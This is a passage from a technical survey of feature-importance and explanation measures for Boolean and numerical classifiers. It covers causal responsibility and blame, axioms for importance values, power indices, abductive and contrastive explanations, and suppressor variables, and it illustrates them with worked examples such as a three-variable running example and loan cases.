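The definition comes from a wider theory of causes by Halpern and Judea Pearl, in which whether something counts as a cause can depend on intermediate events. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If the model includes only who threw, the bottle breaks when either of them throws, and each has a responsibility of 1/2. If the model also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's responsibility is 0. A table of a classifier's inputs and outputs is like the first model, because it leaves out the steps in between.

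### Blame as expected responsibility

Measuring responsibility requires knowing all the facts. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as expected responsibility, given what someone knew before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one of them has live bullets, but nobody knows which. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a blame of 1/10. Blame can also be measured relative to what a person should have known. A doctor who gives a drug without knowing its dangers has no blame relative to their own beliefs, but may have a lot relative to the medical literature.

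For a classifier, we can turn responsibility into a global measure, called blame, by taking its expectation over all possible instances. In the running example, the switch x1 has a responsibility of 1 in four rows and 1/2 in the other four, so its blame is 3/4. x2 has a responsibility of 1 in the four rows where x1 = 1. Where x1 = 0, it has a responsibility of 1/2 in the two rows with x2 = x3, because we can change x1 without changing the output, and 0 in the other two. Its blame is therefore 5/8, and by symmetry x3 has the same blame. Blame ranks x1 first, although all three variables have equal influence.

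### Axioms for importance values

Harder, Jantsch and colleagues (2023), in *A Unifying Formal Approach to Importance Values in Boolean Functions*, ask what any reasonable global measure should satisfy. They call a measure an importance value function if it meets five axioms:

- Scores lie between 0 and 1.
- A variable on which the function doesn't depend scores 0.
- If the output always equals a variable, or always equals its opposite, that variable scores 1.
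- Renaming the variables, or swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 for one of them, changes no score except to move it to the new name.
- If two functions use the same component, and the component has more power over the output of the first, then the variables inside it score at least as high in the first function as in the second.

In the last axiom, a component has "more power" in one function than in a second if setting it to 1 makes the first output 1 whenever it makes the second output 1, and setting it to 0 makes the first output 0 whenever it makes the second output 0. Raising the component must also never lower the output of either function. For example, x must score at least as high in "x and y" as in "x and y and z".

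Influence and blame both satisfy all five axioms, so we can't use the axioms to decide whether the switch should come first or tie. In any weighted vote, the axioms do guarantee that a variable with a larger weight never scores lower than one with a smaller weight, though the two may tie. The running example is not a weighted vote, because x1 can push the output either way.

Harder and colleagues distinguish the measures by further, optional properties. One is that putting a component into a larger function shouldn't reverse the order of two variables in that component. Influence has this property, but blame doesn't. In one four-variable function, two variables have blame of 0.630 and 0.719. Adding "or z", where z is a new variable, changes these values to 0.480 and 0.469.

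Part of the reason is the rule that the other changes must not alter the output. Harder and colleagues also study a modified blame without this rule. This version keeps the order of variables inside a component if each extra change multiplies the score by a fixed factor, instead of the score being 1/(1 + k). With 1/(1 + k), the modified version gives all three variables of the running example a blame of 3/4, which restores the tie. But it also gives x3 a responsibility of 1/2 at (1, 0, 1), where moving the switch to make x3 matter would already have changed the decision.

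Influence is the only measure that satisfies the second and third axioms and makes a variable's score the average of its scores in the two functions we get by fixing another variable at 0 and at 1. To prove this, we fix the other variables one after another until only x is left. Each remaining function is then x, its negation or a constant, and by the axioms x scores 1 in the first two and 0 in a constant. The average of these scores is the fraction of settings in which flipping x changes the output, which is the influence of x. In the running example, fixing x1 leaves either x2 or x3, so the score of x2 is the average of 1 and 0.

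The additivity axiom behind the Shapley value is unsuitable here because it forces every score to be 0. Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015) prove this in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* for any additive measure that gives irrelevant variables a score of 0 and doesn't depend on how variables or their values are labelled. The proof uses functions that equal 1 on a single row and 0 elsewhere. Relabelling values turns any of these functions into any other, so a given variable must have the same score in all of them. Adding the functions for all the rows that differ only in that variable gives a function that ignores it, so the equal scores sum to 0 and each must be 0. Every other function is a sum of single-row functions, so its scores are also 0.

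Shapley and Banzhaf values can still produce importance value functions if we turn the Boolean function into a suitable value function. Harder and colleagues give a set of variables the value 1 if some setting of them forces the output to be 1 whatever the other variables are, and 0 otherwise. In the running example, no single variable can do this but any two can, so the Shapley values are 1/3 each and the Banzhaf values are 1/2 each. The Banzhaf version always equals influence if raising a variable never lowers the output. For other functions it can differ from influence, although the two agree in the running example. The result may also depend on which output we want to force. For "x, or exactly one of y and z", the Banzhaf values are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, but for its negation all three are 1/4.

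### Three ways to add up causes

The measures in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick, 2021) explain a single decision, starting from its but-for causes. A but-for cause is a set of variables that we can change to get a different decision, where changing only some of them would not be enough. At (1, 0, 1), the but-for causes are the minimal winning sets from earlier, x1 alone and x2 alone.

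A decision may have a very large number of causes, so Biradar and colleagues summarise them in one score per variable. They consider three measures, and show that each is the only one satisfying its own list of axioms:

- **Responsibility** is 1 divided by the size of the smallest cause containing the variable. Its main axiom is that a smaller smallest cause means a higher score.
- **The Holler–Packel index** counts the causes that contain the variable. Its main axiom is that belonging to additional causes never lowers a score.
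- **The Deegan–Packel index** splits the credit for each cause equally among its members, as before, but adds up the shares instead of averaging them.

The last two indices divide the result by 2ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of variables. Their axioms differ only in what the scores must add up to, so choosing between them means choosing a total that has little independent justification. Biradar and colleagues admit that the Holler–Packel total is not intuitively obvious. They also show that no measure can satisfy the other axioms and have scores that always sum to 1. The scores in the earlier, averaged version of Deegan–Packel do sum to 1, but a new cause can lower the scores of variables outside it.

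In the running example, responsibility is again 1, 1 and 0, and both indices are 1/4, 1/4 and 0. This version of responsibility usually matches Chockler and Halpern's, but not when changes cancel. Suppose the output is 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1, or if a, b and c are all 1. At (0, 0, 0), changing both a and b leaves the output at 0, but changing c as well makes it 1, so c has a responsibility of 1/3 under Chockler and Halpern's definition. Under the newer definition, c has a responsibility of 0, because changing a or b alone changes the output, which means no minimal set includes c.

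A loan example shows how much the measures can differ. A 22-year-old with a credit score of 0 and $50,000 in the bank applies for a real-estate loan, and a set of rules rejects the application. The rejection has four causes, each a pair of variables: age and purpose, age and credit, age and bank balance, and credit and bank balance.

| Measure | Age | Purpose | Credit | Bank balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
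| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Holler–Packel | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Deegan–Packel | 3/16 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Shapley | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The Shapley values here use a value function that is 1 if changing a set of variables can change the decision and 0 if it can't. If the bank drops two of its rules, only the first two causes remain. The two scores for age then move in opposite directions, which is reasonable because they measure different things. The Holler–Packel score falls from 3/8 to 1/4 because age offers fewer ways to change the decision, while the Shapley value rises from 5/12 to 2/3 because age is now in every cause.

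Biradar and colleagues argue that minimal causes are a better basis for explanations than the full range of sets behind the Shapley value. They also point out a flaw in their own proposal, which is that the Deegan–Packel score can rank a variable that can change the decision alone below one that needs a partner. Before all scores are divided by a common factor, the first variable gets 1, while a variable that belongs to three minimal pairs gets 3/2. Their remedy is to also count larger sets to which the variable is still critical, which leads back to the Shapley and Banzhaf values.

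With the same yes-or-no value function, the Shapley values in the running example are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. SHAP uses the same averaging rule but gives −1/4, −3/8 and +1/8, so the difference for x3 comes entirely from the value function.

The measures agreed more closely on real data. Biradar and colleagues compared six of them on 1,000 people from a census dataset, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores are proportional. Most pairs of measures had an average similarity above 0.9. The Holler–Packel index was the exception, with averages between 0.785 and 0.940. This evidence is limited because the model was a decision tree only five levels deep, which limits how complicated the causes of a decision can be.

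### Sobol indices for numerical outputs

If a model outputs a number, such as a price, asking whether the output changes is too crude. Variance-based indices, which the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' introduced, measure how much of the output's variance comes from each variable. For an output Y and a variable Xᵢ, the first-order index and the total index are

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y) and Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y),

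where X₋ᵢ means all the variables except Xᵢ. The first is the share of the variance that Xᵢ explains by itself. The second is the share that remains, on average, when we know everything except Xᵢ, so it includes the interactions of Xᵢ with other variables.

In the running example, knowing x1 alone leaves the expected output at 1/2, so its first-order index is 0. x2 and x3 each have a first-order index of 1/4. The other half of the variance comes from interactions, 1/4 from x1 with x2 and 1/4 from x1 with x3. Each variable therefore has a total index of 1/2. The total indices add up to 3/2 because each interaction is counted once for each of its two variables.

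These totals match the influences because, when outputs are written as −1 and 1, a variable's influence equals the expected variance of the output when only that variable is random and the others are fixed. O'Donnell leaves the proof as an exercise. This expected variance is the numerator in the formula for Tᵢ, and the denominator here is 1.

The indices are easy to interpret only if the variables are independent. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, point out that the variance left after observing a variable has no direct causal meaning. In the town where postcode reveals income and the loan model uses only income, postcode has a first-order index of 1. Income has a total index of 0, because it cannot vary once the postcode is known.

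### Changes that could not happen

The main objection to all these measures is that the changed input may be impossible. For example, if an applicant's age is changed from 50 to 20 but their 25 years of employment are kept, the result is an applicant who could not exist. The training data contains no such case, so the model's output may be arbitrary. Responsibility is especially prone to this problem because calculating it can require changing several variables at once.

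The usual reply is that the question is about the model, which can be run even on impossible combinations of inputs. Biradar and colleagues therefore assume that no input causes another, which loses some generality but means they don't need to know the real causal relations. This reply works if we want to know whether a classifier uses gender, but it is much weaker if an applicant wants to know what to change, because in real life earning more may also reduce their debts.

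Another reply is to exclude unreasonable changes. Chockler and Halpern allow a list of permitted settings, which can rule out, for example, the case where Billy throws perfectly and still misses. Datta and colleagues' 2015 measure goes further and counts only changes that lead from one case in the dataset to another. They tested it on Google's advertising system, where they could create every combination of gender, age group and language. Language had the most influence on an ad in Spanish, which only browsers set to Spanish received.

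Ordinary datasets may contain no two cases that differ in just one variable, as Datta and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that in the running example x3 is always the opposite of x2. Four rows remain, and no two of them differ only in x2. The measure then gives x2 an influence of zero, even though the output at (1, 0, 1) is a copy of x2.

Janzing and colleagues avoid impossible cases by changing only what a variable adds to the effects of its own causes. If train A delays train B, and B delays train C, they ask what would happen if B added no delay beyond what it inherited from A, rather than what would happen if B ran on time. Such changes preserve the usual relations between variables, so they create no combination that couldn't occur. But they require a causal model of how the inputs arise, and two causal models that fit the same data equally well can give different answers.

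## Relevance as membership in a smallest sufficient set

Researchers in formal explainability, who apply automated reasoning to machine-learning models, define relevance by what guarantees a decision, whereas the measures based on changing a variable start from what would have altered it. They call a variable relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, which is a set of variables whose values guarantee the decision but would no longer do so if any variable were removed from the set.

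According to *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), two groups arrived at this idea separately. In 2018 Shih, Choi and Darwiche proposed it for Boolean classifiers built from Bayesian networks. In 2019 Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva applied it to classifiers in general and connected it with abduction, reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

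Let v be the instance. A set S of variables is sufficient if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v).

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set of variables that stops being sufficient if we drop any of its members. It is "smallest" only in this sense, so another abductive explanation of the same decision may have fewer variables.

A contrastive explanation instead shows why the model didn't make another decision. A set Y of variables can change the decision if some input x agrees with v on every variable outside Y and f(x) ≠ f(v). Y is a contrastive explanation if it can change the decision and no smaller set inside it can. Contrastive explanations are the same sets as the but-for causes of a decision.

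In the running example at (1, 0, 1), fixing x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 forces the output to be 0. No other pair does, because the output still depends on x2 when x1 and x3 are fixed, and on the switch, x1, when x2 and x3 are fixed. The only abductive explanation is therefore {x1, x2}, which gives the rule that if x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the output is 0. The contrastive explanations are {x1} and {x2}. Since x3 appears in none of these sets, it is irrelevant.

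In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compare this instance with (1, 1, 1), where the same classifier outputs 1. There the abductive explanations are {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}, since x1 makes no difference when x2 and x3 are both 1. All three variables are relevant, even though flipping x1 alone would not change the output. The contrastive explanations are {x2} and {x1, x3}.

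### Why each kind determines the other

A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set, and it is minimal if removing any element would stop it from being a hitting set. The abductive explanations of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. Ignatiev and colleagues showed this in 2020, building on Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faults.

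To prove this, suppose S is not sufficient. Then some input agrees with v on S but gets a different decision, so the variables outside S include a contrastive explanation that has no member in S. Conversely, if S has no member in some contrastive explanation, we can change the decision by changing that explanation's variables without touching S, so S is not sufficient. S is therefore sufficient exactly when it hits every contrastive explanation, and the irreducible sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets. Similarly, changing the variables in Y can change the decision exactly when the variables outside Y contain no abductive explanation, which means that Y hits every abductive explanation.

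Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023) give an example of both kinds in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*. A bank lends to anyone over 20 who wants the money for education, to anyone with a credit score above 700, and to anyone with more than $50,000 in the bank. A 30-year-old applicant who wants to study and has a credit score of 750 and $60,000 in the bank passes all three tests. The abductive explanations are {age, purpose}, {credit} and {balance}. To be refused, the applicant would have to fail all three tests, so the contrastive explanations are {age, credit, balance} and {purpose, credit, balance}.

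Because of this duality, the same variables are relevant whether we define relevance with abductive or contrastive explanations. For each variable in a minimal hitting set, some set in the collection contains that variable and no other member of the hitting set, since otherwise we could drop it. Every variable in a contrastive explanation therefore also belongs to an abductive one, and vice versa.

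### What irrelevance does not rule out

Huang and Marques-Silva use Occam's razor to justify leaving out x3. Any sufficient set that contains x3 is still sufficient without it, so there is no reason to mention it. This is convincing if an explanation has to be a guarantee, but a guarantee uses only facts that support the decision. The output is also 0 at (1, 0, 0), where x3 is relevant because x2 = 0 and x3 = 0 together force that output. At (1, 0, 1), x3 = 1 favours an output of 1.

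The same thing happens in any model where a better value of a variable never hurts the applicant. If an applicant with a perfect repayment record is refused, the record is irrelevant to the refusal, because fixing it at its best value can't help to guarantee a refusal. SHAP's score of +1/8 for x3 reflects this kind of influence against the decision, though Marques-Silva and his co-authors regard any nonzero score for an irrelevant variable as misleading.

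If the output is a number, requiring the fixed variables to guarantee its exact value is usually too strict. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) treats two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. The choice of tolerance can change which variables are relevant. For example, the function 2·x1 + x2, where both variables are 0 or 1, has output 3 at (1, 1). With a tolerance of 0.5, the only abductive explanation is {x1, x2}. With a tolerance of 1, fixing x1 is enough, and x2 becomes irrelevant. With a tolerance of 2, fixing either variable is enough, so x2 is relevant again.

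### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, relax the guarantee. They call a set S δ-relevant if

P( f(y) = f(v) | y agrees with v on S ) ≥ δ,

where each variable outside S is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. With δ = 1 this is ordinary sufficiency. In general a higher δ requires a larger set.

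In the running example, fixing x2 = 0 leaves an expected output of 1/4, as in the SHAP calculation, so the output stays 0 with probability 3/4. The set {x2} is therefore sufficient for any δ up to 3/4, and a higher δ requires {x1, x2}. Wäldchen and colleagues use these probabilities to find a small set with a high enough value, whereas SHAP divides the value among the variables.

A sufficient set remains sufficient when we add variables, but a δ-relevant set may not remain δ-relevant. For example, adding x3 to {x2} lowers the probability from 3/4 to 1/2. As a result, a δ-relevant set may be reducible even if we can't drop any single variable from it, because dropping several at once might still work.

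### Counting explanations

A decision can have many abductive explanations, so if the bank gives its successful applicant only the explanation {age, purpose}, the applicant can't tell whether credit score played any part. Listing every relevant variable doesn't help much either. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) points out that many variables can be relevant, so relevance may be too weak to rank them.

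Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, turn relevance into a graded measure. The formal feature attribution (FFA) of a variable is the proportion of abductive explanations that contain it. One of their examples is a model that adds up the outputs of three small decision trees and predicts a low income if the total is negative. For one man the total is −0.4073. If we fix only his education and working hours, the highest outputs the trees can reach are 0.0770, −0.0200 and −0.0580, which add up to −0.0010. The total therefore stays negative, so {education, hours} is sufficient for the prediction. This set is one of two abductive explanations, and the other is {education, marital status}. Education has an FFA of 1, and hours and marital status have 1/2 each.

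FFA does not account for the size of an explanation, so Yu and colleagues also define a weighted version that divides each explanation's credit equally among its members. Biradar and colleagues recognised these measures as the Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel indices with abductive explanations in place of but-for causes, except that Yu and colleagues' measures also divide by the number of explanations. Biradar and colleagues make the same substitution in the responsibility index.

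The replacement can change the scores. At (1, 0, 1), the responsibility of x1 and of x2 falls from 1 to 1/2, because changing either one alone changes the output, but both must be fixed to guarantee it. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) describes FFA as an "unbiased" measure of influence, which is hard to defend because the result depends on which kind of explanation we count. At (1, 1, 1), x2 is in both abductive explanations while x1 and x3 are in one each, but all three variables are in exactly one of the two contrastive explanations.

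### The sufficiency game

Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, compare a decision to a vote. A set of fixed variables is a winning coalition if it is sufficient, which gives the value function

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient, and 0 otherwise.

A variable gets credit only when it is critical, meaning that adding it makes an insufficient set sufficient. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik measured voters' power the same way in 1954. At (1, 0, 1), whichever of x1 and x2 is added later makes the set sufficient, so the Shapley values of x1, x2 and x3 are 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

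For (1, 1, 1) and the successful loan application, the indices give these scores:

| Measure | x1 | x2 | x3 | Age, purpose (each) | Credit, balance (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFA | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Weighted FFA | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley, sufficiency game | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| Banzhaf, sufficiency game | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |

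FFA gives the same value to a credit score that guarantees the loan by itself and an age that guarantees it only together with another variable. Responsibility gives the same value to x2, which is in every sufficient set, as to x1 and x3, which are not.

The Shapley values are the same as in the earlier game, where a set won if it could change the decision. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, prove this from the duality. A set can change the decision exactly when the variables outside it are not sufficient. So the variable that makes the set sufficient in one order of arrival makes a change possible in the reverse order, and the Shapley value weights both orders equally. The same argument works for the Banzhaf index but not for the indices that count explanations, which is why changing the kind of explanation can change their scores.

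The same framework can measure how many variables a guarantee tends to need. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) defines versions of the indices that depend only on the number of variables, not on which ones. In the sufficiency game, its version of the Shapley value is the average gain from fixing one more variable. For the first, second and third variable fixed, this gain is 0, 1/3 and 2/3 at (1, 0, 1), and 0, 2/3 and 1/3 at (1, 1, 1). A random pair of variables is therefore twice as likely to guarantee the output at (1, 1, 1) as at (1, 0, 1).

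### Counting the counterexamples a set excludes

The sufficiency game gives all insufficient sets the same value, even if one of them almost guarantees the decision. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) addresses this with scores called AxFi. Each contrastive explanation Y has a weight w, the number of inputs that differ from the explained input in exactly the variables in Y and get a different decision. Fixing any variable in Y rules out these counterexamples, so the value of a set S is the total weight of the contrastive explanations that share a variable with S, divided by the number n of contrastive explanations.

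This value function is a sum of simple terms, which gives the Shapley version a short formula:

AxFi(i) = (1/n) · Σ w(Y) / |Y|,

where the sum runs over the contrastive explanations Y that contain i. The Banzhaf version replaces |Y| with 2 to the power |Y| − 1.

Huang and colleagues give an example with three variables in which the three possible pairs are both the contrastive and the abductive explanations, so every index in the table above would score the variables equally. But the pair {1, 2} has one counterexample, {1, 3} has four and {2, 3} has two, so the AxFi scores for variables 1, 2 and 3 are 5/6, 1/2 and 1. These counts depend partly on how many values each variable can take, and the software uses proportions instead. If all the weights are 1, AxFi is the Deegan–Packel index for contrastive explanations.

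### What separates the indices

Létoffé and colleagues consider two properties mandatory. A variable's score must be nonzero exactly when the variable is relevant, and it must not change when the classes are renamed. The second property matters when classes have no natural order, such as "cat", "dog" and "horse", because computing an expected output requires assigning them numbers. All the indices in this section have both properties, which is a reason to prefer them to SHAP but not to choose one of them over another.

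The measures do differ in what their scores add up to. The Shapley values of the sufficiency game always sum to 1, as do the weighted FFA scores. As with but-for causes, this conflicts with Biradar and colleagues' requirement that a variable's score must not change if the explanations containing it stay the same. To see the conflict, assume symmetry and a score of zero for irrelevant variables. For the function x1 at (1, 1), the only abductive explanation is {x1}, so x1 must score 1. For "x1 or x2" at (1, 1), the explanations are {x1} and {x2}. The explanation containing x1 has not changed, so x1 must still score 1. By symmetry, x2 must also score 1, which makes the total 2.

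The conflict concerns comparisons between different models. Létoffé and colleagues use a weaker requirement that applies within one decision. If every explanation containing variable A also contains variable B, then B must score at least as high as A. The Shapley value of the sufficiency game satisfies this requirement. Which requirement matters depends on whether users will compare scores across decisions or only rank the variables within one.

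Létoffé and colleagues also argue from examples. Suppose a decision has three abductive explanations, {a}, {b, c, d, e, f} and {b, c, d, e, g}. FFA gives a only 1/3 but gives b 2/3, although a guarantees the decision by itself. Weighted FFA ranks a higher, with 1/3 against 2/15, and the Shapley value of the sufficiency game widens the gap to 17/21 against 3/70. In their example against responsibility, one variable appears in a single explanation of size two and another in nine of size three (the paper counts ten, but lists one twice). Responsibility ranks the first variable higher, with 1/2 against 1/3. They consider the FFA and responsibility rankings clearly wrong. That judgment rests on intuition, because FFA is correct as a count of how many explanations contain a variable. The first example shows that such a count can be a poor measure of influence.

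Biradar and colleagues tested the three counting indices on classifiers designed to hide their bias. The classifier for COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, uses only race on realistic inputs. On unrealistic inputs it switches to two artificial variables, which misleads methods that test a model on such inputs. LIME never placed race among the top three variables. FFA and weighted FFA, tested in unscaled forms that give the same rankings, placed it first in 84.5% of cases, and responsibility did so in 92.1%. Responsibility's higher rate is less impressive than it looks, because the experiment allowed ties and responsibility also placed each artificial variable first in 60.1% of cases, compared with 15.7% for FFA and weighted FFA.

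The choice of index also affects rankings on ordinary data. Huang and colleagues found that, on a dataset about reoffending, the Shapley and Banzhaf versions of AxFi often gave the same top variables, while AxFi and weighted FFA gave different ones.

### Guarantees against impossible cases

A guarantee has to hold for every conceivable input, including impossible ones. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, acknowledge that this can make explanations unnecessarily long. In their example, a model predicts a high income for a married man who finished high school and works in sales. The only abductive explanation is {education, marital status, occupation, relationship}, where his relationship is "husband". Marital status is included only because the model might decide differently about an unmarried husband.

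Their remedy is to check the guarantee only on inputs that satisfy background constraints, such as "if the relationship is husband, the person is married". Marital status then drops out of the explanation. A sufficient set remains sufficient when there are fewer inputs to check, so constraints can shorten abductive explanations but never lengthen them. Contrastive explanations can only get longer or disappear, because the constraints may rule out the changes that would have altered the decision. Here {marital status} is no longer a contrastive explanation, since changing it alone would produce an unmarried husband, which the constraint excludes.

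Yu and colleagues obtain the constraints from the dataset. They remove the column of decisions, treat each remaining variable in turn as the target, and search for short if-then rules that hold in every row. Such a rule may still be false outside the data. For example, their six-row illustration supports the rule that anyone with a master's degree has a professional occupation. They therefore also report which rules an explanation relied on, so that a person can reject the explanation if a rule looks wrong.

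Constraints can also make a variable relevant. Suppose x3 is always the opposite of x2 in the running example. At (1, 0, 1), x3 = 1 now implies x2 = 0, so {x1, x3} guarantees the output, just as {x1, x2} does. x3 becomes relevant, even though the classifier doesn't use it when x1 = 1. Likewise, in the town where postcode reveals income, postcode alone would explain every decision of a loan model that uses only income. Adding constraints therefore makes the logical definition describe the data more and the model less.

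Cooper and Amgoud (2024) say in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that such extra explanations can become very numerous. They remove redundant ones by comparing coverage, the set of instances an explanation applies to. Under the constraint above, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} both cover only (1, 0, 1), so listing both adds no information about which cases the rule covers. But we can't determine from coverage which of the two variables the classifier used.

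Another possible reply to the objection is to use a probabilistic guarantee, so that a few strange inputs can no longer force extra variables into the explanation. But Wäldchen and colleagues treat all combinations of the free variables as equally likely, so impossible inputs still count towards the probability. A full answer would need probabilities that reflect which inputs occur in practice.

The simplest response is to check only a sample of real cases, such as the training data. Létoffé and colleagues' 2026 overview recommends this for complex models, where checking every input is too slow. The guarantee then covers only the sample. If the sample for the running example contained only rows with x1 = 1, {x2} would be sufficient and x1 would be irrelevant. A new case with x1 = 0 could then break the rule. At (0, 0, 1), for example, x2 is 0 but the output is 1.

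## Relevance as association with the quantity predicted

We can apply every definition so far without knowing what a model is supposed to predict or how well it predicts it. Stefan Haufe's research group in Berlin thinks this is why explanations mislead people. Someone who hears that a variable was important for a diagnosis will usually conclude that it is related to the disease. The group therefore wants to call a variable important only if it carries information about the target.

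Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) give a medical example in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence). A disease changes the level of a marker in the body. The marker's normal level also differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose the disease more accurately. An explanation method may then give sex a high score, and a clinician may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease. Sex is a suppressor variable here because it is unrelated to the target but lets the model cancel noise in the marker. Lighting can play the same role in photographs.

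### The statistical association property

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, turn this view into a requirement on explanation methods. A method has the statistical association property if, for every variable xⱼ,

the score of xⱼ indicates importance ⇒ xⱼ and the target are statistically dependent.

Two variables are dependent if knowing one changes the probabilities of the other. A score "indicates importance" if it differs from zero by more than estimation error would explain.

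The implication holds in only one direction, so a method with the property may still give zero to a variable that is associated with the target. Even a useless method that gave every variable zero would have the property. Haufe and his co-authors therefore call the property "necessary, though not sufficient".

They call this property necessary because of what people want explanations for. A doctor compares the important variables with medical knowledge to decide whether to trust a model. A geneticist looks for genes connected with a disease. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change, and usually hopes that the change will also make repayment more likely. A high score for a variable unrelated to the target would mislead all of them. But the property isn't enough to make a method safe for these purposes. For example, a method that has it can give a high score to a symptom associated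 with a disease, even though treating the symptom may not cure the disease.

### Two models that need an uninformative variable

The group's main example has a target z that is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and two inputs:

x1 = z + η1 and x2 = η2.

The noise terms η1 and η2 are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviations s1 and s2, and correlation c. x2 contains no information about z, but it does contain information about the noise in x1. The best estimate of η1 from x2 is (c·s1/s2)·x2, and subtracting it from x1 gives

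x1 − (c·s1/s2)·x2.

The best possible classifier predicts 1 if this quantity is positive and −1 otherwise. The standard formula for two normal classes with the same covariance matrix Σ gives the same result, with weights proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the class averages, (2, 0).

The subtraction reduces the variance of the noise from s1² to s1²(1 − c²). Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use s1² = 0.8, s2² = 0.5 and c = 0.8. With these values, using x2 cuts the error rate from about 13% to about 3%. If x1 has a weight of 1, x2 has a weight of −1.01, so the uninformative variable's weight is slightly larger in magnitude. If s1 were three times s2, x2's weight would be −2.4. Keeping only the highest-scoring variables therefore doesn't remove suppressors.

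Haufe and colleagues also use a simpler example, in which X2 is independent of the target Y and X1 = Y − X2. The model X1 + X2 then recovers Y exactly. Suppose X2 and Y have mean zero, and take a case with y = 1 and x2 = 3, so that x1 = −2. If we replace missing variables with random values from the data, the Shapley value of each variable in a sum is its value minus its mean. The scores are −2 for x1 and 3 for x2, which add up to the output of 1. X2 gets the higher score even though it is unrelated to Y, and X1 gets a negative score even though it is the only variable that carries information about Y by itself.

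Since the model's output equals Y, the output is also statistically independent of X2. Haufe and colleagues therefore question the idea that a model "uses" a variable. If X2 rises by 1 in the real world, X1 falls by 1 and the prediction stays the same. But if someone raises X2 by 1 in the data file and leaves X1 alone, the prediction rises by 1. Much of the disagreement about suppressors is about which of these changes a score should describe.

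### Which methods give suppressors a score

Wilming and colleagues derived the scores that common methods give in the correlated-noise example. Whenever c is not zero, all of the following give x2 some importance:

- gradients and Integrated Gradients;
- LIME;
- SHAP, whether or not the substitute values match the known ones;
- permutation importance, the loss of accuracy when a variable's values are shuffled;
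- pixel flipping, which removes variables and measures the loss of accuracy;
- partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one variable changes;
- counterfactual explanations, which find the nearest input with a different decision.

Haufe and colleagues add some methods that pass scores backwards through a neural network. For a linear model, many of these scores are the weight of x2 or a multiple of it. Testing an explanation by deleting variables and checking whether accuracy falls has the same problem, because deleting a suppressor makes the model less accurate.

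Several methods correctly give x2 a score of zero in this example. One is the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM), which finds the average output for each value of a variable and measures how much this average varies. The score is zero because the best classifier removes from its output everything that x2 predicts, so the average output is the same for every value of x2.

For Shapley values, the result depends on the value function. In the example with X1 = Y − X2, suppose that Y and X2 have equal variances and that the value of a set of variables is R², the share of the target's variance that a linear model explains. If we train a new model for each set, x1 alone explains 1/2 of the variance, x2 alone explains none, and together they explain all of it, so the Shapley values are 3/4 for x1 and 1/4 for x2. If we instead keep the full model and credit each variable with its standardised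 weight times its correlation with the target, the values are 1 and 0. Wilming and colleagues found the same contrast in the correlated-noise example. Drawing substitutes for the missing variables from their distribution given the known ones doesn't solve the problem. In the case with y = 1 and x2 = 3, if the variables are also normally distributed, x1 gets a SHAP score of 0 and x2 a score of 1.

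### The Pattern approach

Haufe and other brain-imaging researchers proposed a remedy for linear models in 2014. Their Pattern approach scores a variable by its covariance with the model's output f(x):

score of xⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x)).

A model's weights show how to combine the inputs to get the output, while each input's covariance with the output shows how strongly the output is present in that input. The covariance is closer to what a scientist wants to know about a brain region. For the model X1 + X2, whose output is Y, the scores are Var(Y) for X1 and 0 for X2. In the correlated-noise example, x2 also scores 0, because the contribution to the covariance from its direct effect on the output cancels the contribution from its correlation with x1.

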